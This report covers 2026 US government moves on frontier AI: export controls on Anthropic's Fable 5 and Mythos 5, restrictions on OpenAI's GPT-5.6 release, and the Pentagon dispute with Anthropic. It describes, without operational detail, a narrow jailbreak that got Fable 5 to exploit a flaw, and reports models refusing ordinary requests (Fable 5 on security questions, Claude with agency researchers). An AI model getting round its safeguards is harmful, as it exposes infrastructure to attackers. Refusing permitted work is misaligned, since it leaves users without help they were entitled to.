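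In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The exemption covered the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the listed organisations were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Daring Fireball's *White House Grants Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model to 100+ U.S. Institutions* (2026) quotes a news report that put their number at more than 100.

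The model with weaker safeguards therefore came back first. This makes sense if Lutnick counted limits on who could use a model as safeguards. A company that defends power stations needs a model that will discuss attacks, and officials can check a list of 100 organisations. Nobody can vet the whole public that way, so Fable 5 depended much more on its filters.

Anthropic changed those filters during the negotiations by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

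Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, dated 30 June. Spencer Fane lists three commitments that Lutnick attributed to Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The detailed terms are not public. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

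### The part played by other offices

Lutnick signed the letters and took part in the negotiations, so Commerce formally led the process. BIS's part in the decision is harder to establish. The letter relied on BIS's regulations, and Kessler defended it before Congress as based on "our evaluation of the risks". But when members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's job. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no CAISI findings about the models, so it is unclear which assessment Lutnick relied on when he signed.

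The NSA apparently checked Amazon's findings, though only anonymous sources have said so. The evidence for Treasury Secretary Bessent's involvement also comes from those sources, and there is no published explanation of why he was on the calls. He may have joined because the June order gave his department a leading role.

Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, joined the meeting at Commerce on 15 June, according to Reuters' source. The day before, cybersecurity professionals had addressed an open letter to him and Lutnick, so they evidently thought he had some say. More than 120 people eventually signed it, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

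The state, defence and energy departments had no required role. Kessler confirmed there was no interagency review, because an "is informed" letter does not need one. Individual officials from those departments may still have advised on the decision.

### The case for the restriction

Officials' best argument is Anthropic's own statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so anyone who could get past them might gain similar abilities. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal reasoning but accepts that publicly reported facts support concern about foreign military intelligence.

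The jailbreak's risk depends on how much dangerous behaviour it unlocks. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range, while a narrow one works only for a specific kind of request. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and that Amazon's technique was narrow. In its first statement, it said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix the flaws.

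On 30 June, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had also, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Mayer Brown, citing public reports, describes a more serious concern about access to abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. Amazon's report does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

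Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the specific findings were harmless, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. If Fable 5 and a much weaker model can both exploit an easy flaw, the test does not show whether the same jailbreak would let Fable 5 exploit a hard one. Anthropic replies that the technique allowed only routine defensive work. Officials could have tested that claim with a few more days.

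The administration also blamed Anthropic's response. A senior official said the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If officials believed that foreign spies could misuse the model, and the company would not take it down while they investigated, a quick order was a reasonable precaution. But the calls and the order came on the same day, so Anthropic had little time to examine the evidence.

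In a blog post earlier in June, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that hacking was one of the four risks he listed, and that the government appeared to have acted on a third party's assessment, as he had proposed. He had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic argued on 12 June that the order did not meet this part of his proposal, because the government had not followed a transparent process set out in law.

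Kessler gave a more general defence. He expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models, but said that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the June order. The restriction is therefore useful as a warning to other developers, but that is hard to reconcile with calling the order's process voluntary.

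### Lost defensive use

The most common practical objection was that the restriction hurt people who protect computer networks. The White House had wanted American companies to use the new models to repair flaws before adversaries had similar tools. Homeland Security News Wire argues that the restriction wasted some of that time. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, a researcher who had reviewed Amazon's findings said the questions in them were what "normal defenders would ask AI" and called the response an "own goal".

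The loss was probably smaller for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5, because users had already complained that Fable 5 refused too many security questions, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Mythos 5 was the version meant for serious defensive work, and the partners using it lost access for two weeks. Lutnick restored access first to organisations that defend critical infrastructure, which suggests that officials accepted at least part of the objection.

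No published figures show how many repairs the shutdown delayed. Project Glasswing's results from earlier in the year suggest that two weeks could matter. But finding flaws quickly helps only if engineers can also repair them quickly, and partners with a long list of unrepaired flaws could have spent those two weeks repairing them.

It is also uncertain whether the restriction made anyone safer. If Anthropic is right that weaker public models could do the same things, attackers lost very little. If officials were right that the jailbreak revealed a deeper weakness, the shutdown gave Anthropic time to fix it while attackers could not use the model. The Transformer opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* takes the first view and says the shutdown did not improve safety. The new classifier is some evidence for the second view, though Anthropic could have built it while Fable 5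 stayed online.

### Uncertainty for allies and customers

Customers outside the United States lost both models without warning, although no government had accused them of anything. On 14 June, Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, described businesses losing overnight a model they had built their work around. She argued for "sovereign AI" in India, meaning AI that the country controls itself.

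Five senators made a similar point in a letter to the administration on 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They warned that customers and allies may choose Chinese models if they cannot predict whether an American model will stay available. They asked for a public framework in law and an explanation of how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk.

The senators' evidence that customers were already switching is thin. They note that a Chinese AI laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the restriction. Investors may have expected the laboratory to win customers from American companies, but share prices also move for other reasons, and the senators gave no figures on customers.

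In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the United States did not deliberately cut off its allies. He writes that the restriction may have been a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem, but it was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Americans lost access too, which supports his view of the intent. His argument is less reassuring to a European hospital that needs to know whether its software will work next month. When access to Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, American organisations got it first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners four days later.

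### Doubts about the legal basis

Lutnick's letter depends on several legal steps, and critics dispute most of them. The regulations control "technology", defined as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify the controlled item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed for. If the models themselves were the controlled item, Commerce would be treating an AI model, and not just its weights or source code, as a controlled item for the first time.

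Even if a model counts as technology, using it may not count as an export. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a Fable user sees only answers, never the weights or code, and compares the model to ordinary software. Under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could work out the source code from it.

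Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, and that possibility alone does not make providing the software a controlled release, which weakens the reply.

The Harvard Law Review essay describes a different argument for the government from Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, who suggests that each answer a model gives could itself be controlled technology if it helps someone develop a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their answers about cooking or French grammar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which appeared the day before Bloomberg published the letter, called the legal authority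 "plausible" and the facts "murky".

The restriction on Anthropic's foreign employees had a firmer basis where they worked directly with the weights, because access to weights probably counts as a release. But that restriction did the least to address the reported problem, which was what outside users could get Fable 5 to do.

The licence requirement's worldwide scope is another weak point. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet Lutnick required a licence for foreigners from every country. Officials could defend this on practical grounds by arguing that Anthropic had no way to keep Chinese spies out while letting Canadians in. But the section does not clearly authorise a worldwide rule, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for one.

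Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the procedure. In a letter on 18 June, they asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. That answer supports the use of section 744.22 but does not obviously cover section 4817, which has its own process.

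Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether he had the power to impose them.

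Other legal routes also have problems. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control in category 0Y521, a temporary heading for items not yet on the control list. Other developers could then see which abilities require a licence, but BIS would still have to show that using a model remotely is an export.

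## How do officials influence who gets a model when review is voluntary?

Officials influence who gets a model mostly by asking its developer. In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of companies. OpenAI agreed, though no law required it to. Anonymous sources later said that officials would also decide who got early access to future models. The White House denies that it approves releases.

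### Access lists before July 2026

When Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best hacking models in spring 2026, the companies themselves chose who could use them. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing included Microsoft, Apple and Google, according to R&D World. OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies often included large business customers, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which ChinaTechNews reprinted.

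The companies also decided which government agencies could use the models. CISA still lacked Mythos Preview in late April, but it is unclear whether the agency had asked for it.

A developer is in some ways well placed to choose its partners, because it knows how the model behaves and can close the account of anyone who misuses it. But it has a commercial reason to prefer a large customer to a rural water utility that will never pay much, and it usually cannot see classified intelligence about which utilities foreign hackers are targeting.

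Under the June order, developers and officials may choose trusted partners together. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have exclusive access to a model. In principle, a developer and the government could agree never to release a model to the public. The article also reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies seeking trusted-partner status to approach the agencies early.

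### The GPT-5.6 request

By late June, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to an anonymous source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Neither office has the power to stop a release. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had restricted Anthropic's models 12 days earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and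 approved GPT-5.6.

OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some access would run through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for using AI models.

Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it sent officials the names. But Altman told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Axios also reported that the government had approved the companies. The memo is probably the better evidence, because OpenAI had a reason to describe the arrangement mildly in public.

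Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results give that comparison some support. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

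It is less clear how much the request changed. In its statement, OpenAI cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as one of its own reasons for a phased release. But Altman wrote in a public post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". If so, the request delayed public access by 13 days. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

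OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from network defenders and others. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that restricting access would undercut the president's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, agreed that officials had overreacted, but said this was because they had earlier dismissed the risks and hired no experts. He told Politico that they now had an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, PYMNTS reported.

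### Reports of wider control

On 17 July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases to selected partners. CNBC wrote that this left the future of Glasswing and Daybreak in doubt.

A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Meetings and tests with government experts are "voluntary", the official said, and decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". CNBC's article quotes no response from Anthropic or OpenAI.

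The White House's answer is legally correct, because the June order requires no approval. It is harder to reconcile with Altman's memo about GPT-5.6, unless the official meant that OpenAI could have refused. CNBC's claim about future models comes from anonymous sources, and no published document confirms it. The change also began before July. On 26 June, the day OpenAI started its preview, Lutnick let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again.

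There is less evidence about later models. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. She mentions no request to limit who could use it. There is also no known public account of a request like the one for GPT-5.6 for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, or any later model. Officials may have made no such requests, or the companies may have kept them private.

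The government has not published its list of trusted partners either, Nolan (2026) reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A month later, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership might be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", although outsiders did not know how the programme worked. A hospital that wants early access therefore cannot tell whether to apply to the developer, CISA or the White House. The Accord companies' commitments of 3 December cover auditors, board committees and internal controls, but CNA's report on them does not mention access lists.

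### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Some of the confusion concerns Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration launched on 14 July. The June order required the treasury secretary to set it up in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA.

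The clearinghouse handles flaws that people have found, often with AI. Suppose a bank uses a model to scan a free program that thousands of companies rely on, and finds a way to break in. The bank can report the flaw to Gold Eagle. Officials and their industry partners then check that the flaw is real, weigh its urgency against other reports, and help get a fix to the companies that use the program. They also coordinate scanning so that banks don't all search the same code.

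The White House (2026) said at launch that Gold Eagle was already collecting and ranking flaws. The clearinghouse uses existing powers and budgets, and companies take part voluntarily. Its success depends on whether they trust it enough to share what they find, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Building that trust may take time, because a company that reports a flaw in its own systems tells the government where it is vulnerable.

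None of this work requires officials to decide who may use a model. The bank in the example already has one, and Gold Eagle receives only what the bank found with it. But an anonymous source told CNBC that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of "greenlighting" which companies can use new models. The next day, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) also linked the clearinghouse to these decisions, relying on CNBC's report.

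The White House's announcement does not mention access to models, and the Treasury, rather than the White House, formally leads the clearinghouse. The source may have confused the clearinghouse with the selection of trusted partners, which the June order treats separately. The two could still overlap in practice, because the same agencies take part in both and a company already repairing flaws through Gold Eagle would be an obvious candidate for early access to the next model.

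### Why a company may agree to a request it could refuse

The most obvious reason developers go along with officials is fear of export controls, which Lutnick had already used against Anthropic. Insurance Journal (2026) wrote in June that the government was now willing to use extraordinary powers to make AI developers do what it wanted. The Center for American Progress calls the restriction on Anthropic an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

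But OpenAI had begun working with officials on GPT-5.6 before that restriction, according to Axios' source, so fear of export controls cannot explain all of its cooperation. That fear may help explain why OpenAI accepted stricter terms than it had expected. No published account reports that any official threatened the company with export controls.

Government contracts give companies another reason to agree. OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic in a contract dispute, according to the Center for American Progress. NSPM-11 directs agency heads to end agreements over certain conduct, and it is unclear whether ignoring a request about a release would count. A company with large federal contracts might agree to such a request rather than risk losing them.

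Companies that cooperate also gain access to the officials who write the rules. OpenAI said it was accepting the limited preview while it worked with the administration on the testing framework and a "repeatable process" for later releases. It could have lost some influence over that process if it had refused. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented the framework in August.

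Just Security's article argues that leading developers may benefit from a voluntary system because their access to officials helps them shape it and keep competitors out. Smaller developers told Nolan they had a similar worry, that customers might come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. OpenAI's stated objections to the process suggest it did not want this particular arrangement, though it could dislike customer-by-customer approval and still welcome some federal review.

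Companies also risk their reputations if they ignore officials' requests. If OpenAI had ignored the request and criminals had used GPT-5.6 to shut down a hospital, customers, courts and Congress would have asked why the company hadn't complied. Insurance Journal noted that the largest AI start-ups were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to dislike open disputes with the government.

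OpenAI could also expect to lose little by agreeing. It hoped for a broad release within weeks, and its main rival's best public model was offline when the preview began. A company facing a six-month delay would have had much more reason to refuse.

### Persuasion and coercion in law

Officials may try to persuade a company, even forcefully, but the First Amendment limits how much pressure they can apply. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had told insurers at Lloyd's of London that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these claims, if true, described coercion that violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An official may criticise a group's views, but may not threaten the group's business partners with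 government action to punish or suppress those views.

The justices distinguished a threat from an argument by considering the official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive, and a polite request from a powerful regulator can still be a threat.

On the first factor, the GPT-5.6 request looks like persuasion. OpenAI and Altman both call it a request, although its exact wording is not public. The evidence on power is mixed. The two White House offices that made the request could not punish OpenAI themselves, but Altman also spoke to Lutnick, who could. A judge would have to decide whether Lutnick was adding his authority to the request or just asking about the tests.

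The published evidence that officials coerced OpenAI is weak. OpenAI did not say it felt threatened. Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, although a company that feared the government would also have reason to say so. No public evidence shows that anyone mentioned bad consequences to OpenAI. The restriction on Anthropic could have made a spoken threat unnecessary, but a court would probably want more evidence than the timing. A message in which an official linked the release to an export licence or a contract would make the case for coercion much stronger.

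Even proof of a threat might not be enough, because *Vullo* protects speech. The NRA said Vullo had punished it for its views on guns, whereas officials said they were worried about hacking. In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026), John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE called AI an "extraordinarily powerful expressive technology". A court could agree that a model's answers deserve some protection and still find that officials restricted the model because of its abilities.

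*Vullo* would apply more directly if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers in exchange for a quick release. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine officials making such demands in secret, but offers no evidence that they have.

OpenAI could instead argue that officials had no legal authority to control the release. That would also be difficult because federal courts generally review only an agency's final decisions, and a request that a company accepts may not be one. Customers left off the list would have to show that the government, rather than OpenAI's own judgement, kept them out. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, also decided in 2024, social media users who complained that the government had pressured platforms lost because they could not show a similar connection.

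### The dispute over "de facto licensing"

Critics use "de facto licensing" to mean that companies need the government's permission in practice, though not in law. They disagree about when this began. In a June post, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) traces it to the June order. The Center for American Progress argues that the order, the restriction on Anthropic, the GPT-5.6 request and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one.

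They also want different things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

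A real licence would restrict companies more, but it would also give them rights they lack now. The table compares the federal role in releasing a covered frontier model with the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) approval of a new drug.

| | New drug | Covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order and an unpublished framework |
| Can the company sell without approval? | No | Yes, under the order |
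| Criteria | The law requires evidence that the drug is safe and effective | Classified benchmark; no published criteria for trusted partners |
| Deadline | 180 days, unless the company agrees to more | Up to 30 days of government access before partners get the model; no published deadline for ending a limited release |
| Explanation of a refusal | The FDA must give its reasons | The order requires none |
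| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal court | The order provides none |

The difference between voluntary review and licensing matters most after the government's access period. In June, OpenAI knew that officials supported a broad release if further testing raised no concerns, but no rule set a deadline or specified who would decide. Under a licensing system, OpenAI could have pointed to a standard and a deadline. But it kept the legal right to ignore the government's request, whereas a drug company cannot sell a product that fails to meet the licensing standard.

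The government would also need a law to require licences, and courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without one, according to Just Security's article. This gives the administration a reason to rely on requests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected to this reliance on "secret, voluntary rules" in a post that Forlini quotes.

The administration answers that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and that companies make the final decision. Axios' source defended the GPT-5.6 request more narrowly, saying it reflected the model's power rather than a new interest in regulation.

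That defence is reasonable for a single model, and a 13-day delay that the company accepted is mild compared with most licensing, but neither point shows that companies are free to refuse. Nobody has reported a case in which a developer turned down such a request and released its model without consequences. The closest known example suggests that refusing can have consequences, since Anthropic, according to anonymous accounts, had not agreed to withdraw Fable 5 when Lutnick restricted it.

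## What happens when departments disagree about the same company?

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began removing the company's AI models from military systems. By late April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Both could happen because buying a model, testing it and coordinating policy are separate powers. President Trump could have imposed a single policy. In February he ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but seven weeks later White House officials were discussing new work with the company.

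### The disputed contract terms

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's final ruling in the dispute. The prohibition existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had little chance of catching a breach because it could not see what the military asked the model.

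In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials wanted a contract that let the department and its contractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

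Pentagon officials objected on principle, arguing that the military should decide how to use a product within the law and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time for permission to go beyond one of its limits. Anthropic replied that it had never sought to control military operations and had proposed contract language saying so, according to Lin's earlier ruling from March, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The two accounts may describe the same offer, since Anthropic could see an exception on request as a concession even though a commander in the middle of an operation would see it as a delay.

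Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. According to Lin, only two restrictions were still in dispute when the talks failed. Michael may have meant the older terms that the new contract would have replaced, or he may have exaggerated.

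### What a supply-chain-risk designation forbids

The government normally gives contractors notice and a chance to respond before it bans them. A supply-chain-risk designation lets officials skip much of that process, for example when a foreign supplier might be hiding malicious code in military equipment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on 3 March.

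| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | Secretary of defense | Executive agencies |
| Scope of Anthropic's exclusion | The Pentagon's national security systems | The Pentagon's "covered procurements" |
| Does it apply to subcontractors? | Yes | Yes |
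| Does it require hostile intent? | Yes, according to Lin | No, according to two of three appeals judges |
| Court that heard Anthropic's case | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |

Before using section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress.

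Both designations concern what the Pentagon buys, directly or through contractors. For example, a company that builds a command system for the army could not use Claude in that system, but could still use it to answer customers' questions in its civilian business.

Hegseth had announced a much wider ban in a social media post on 27 February, writing that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer conceded that this statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". He also agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a military system under the section 3252 designation. It is unclear whether section 4713 would also allow this.

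The designations did not bind civilian agencies. The ban that applied to them came from Trump, who posted his own order about an hour before Hegseth's and cited no statute.

### The phase-out

Hegseth had met Amodei on 24 February and given him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he suggested, the government could declare the company essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

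On 27 February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. Many agencies complied quickly, according to Lin's August ruling. The Treasury ended all use, the Department of Homeland Security planned to block Anthropic's tools on its networks, and offices in the Commerce Department removed them. The agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's AI.

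On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems. The official, who had jointly recommended the section 3252 designation, was probably Kirsten Davies, whom Trump later nominated for national cyber director.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished the removal. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. When CNBC asked Michael in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said the Pentagon was not using it for war or supply chain activities, but did not rule out other uses.

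### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the section 3252 designation. Michael, who is also the Pentagon's technology chief, said the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). He had some legal basis, because Lin's decision did not affect the section 4713 designation.

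The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that second designation on 8 April. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had told the courts it could lose billions of dollars. Michael's CNBC interviewer said the company had gone public in November at almost $2 trillion. So the dispute evidently did not cripple it, although Lin had blocked the broadest measures within a month.

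In her final ruling, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's only analysis of the risk was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that it had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, and that Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would fail. She read Section 3252 as being about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

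The technical evidence helped Anthropic too. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government no longer defended that part of the memo and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a vulnerability in a future model. Lin said this risk also applied to many other technology suppliers.

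The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable and resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. In the majority's view, section 4713 covers the danger that a model's refusal to cooperate in combat could lead to deaths, even if the supplier means no harm.

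Lin had read similar evidence differently. When Claude refused some questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, she noted, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that, before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to an operation one of his executives had questioned.

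The differences between the two statutes explain part of the split. Steptoe writes that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found unlawful retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims over a decision the same secretary made on the same day.

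On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before formally making it, and argued that the reasons came afterwards. They also warned that developers would be reluctant to set limits on their models if any limit the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

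On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that prediction. No decision had been reported by early December, so the section 4713 designation remained in force. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) warned in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that federal contractors relying on Anthropic's models still faced legal risk and disruption.

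### What other offices did in the same months

The table sets the government's moves against Anthropic beside its cooperation with the company.

| 2026 | Against Anthropic | With Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Trump orders every agency to stop using its products | |
| 3–4 March | Hegseth makes two designations | Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close" to a contract |
| April | The Pentagon defends the section 4713 designation in court | The NSA and NASA reportedly begin using Mythos; the White House budget office reportedly prepares for other agencies to use it |
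| May | The Pentagon continues its phase-out | CAISI's renegotiated testing agreement becomes public |
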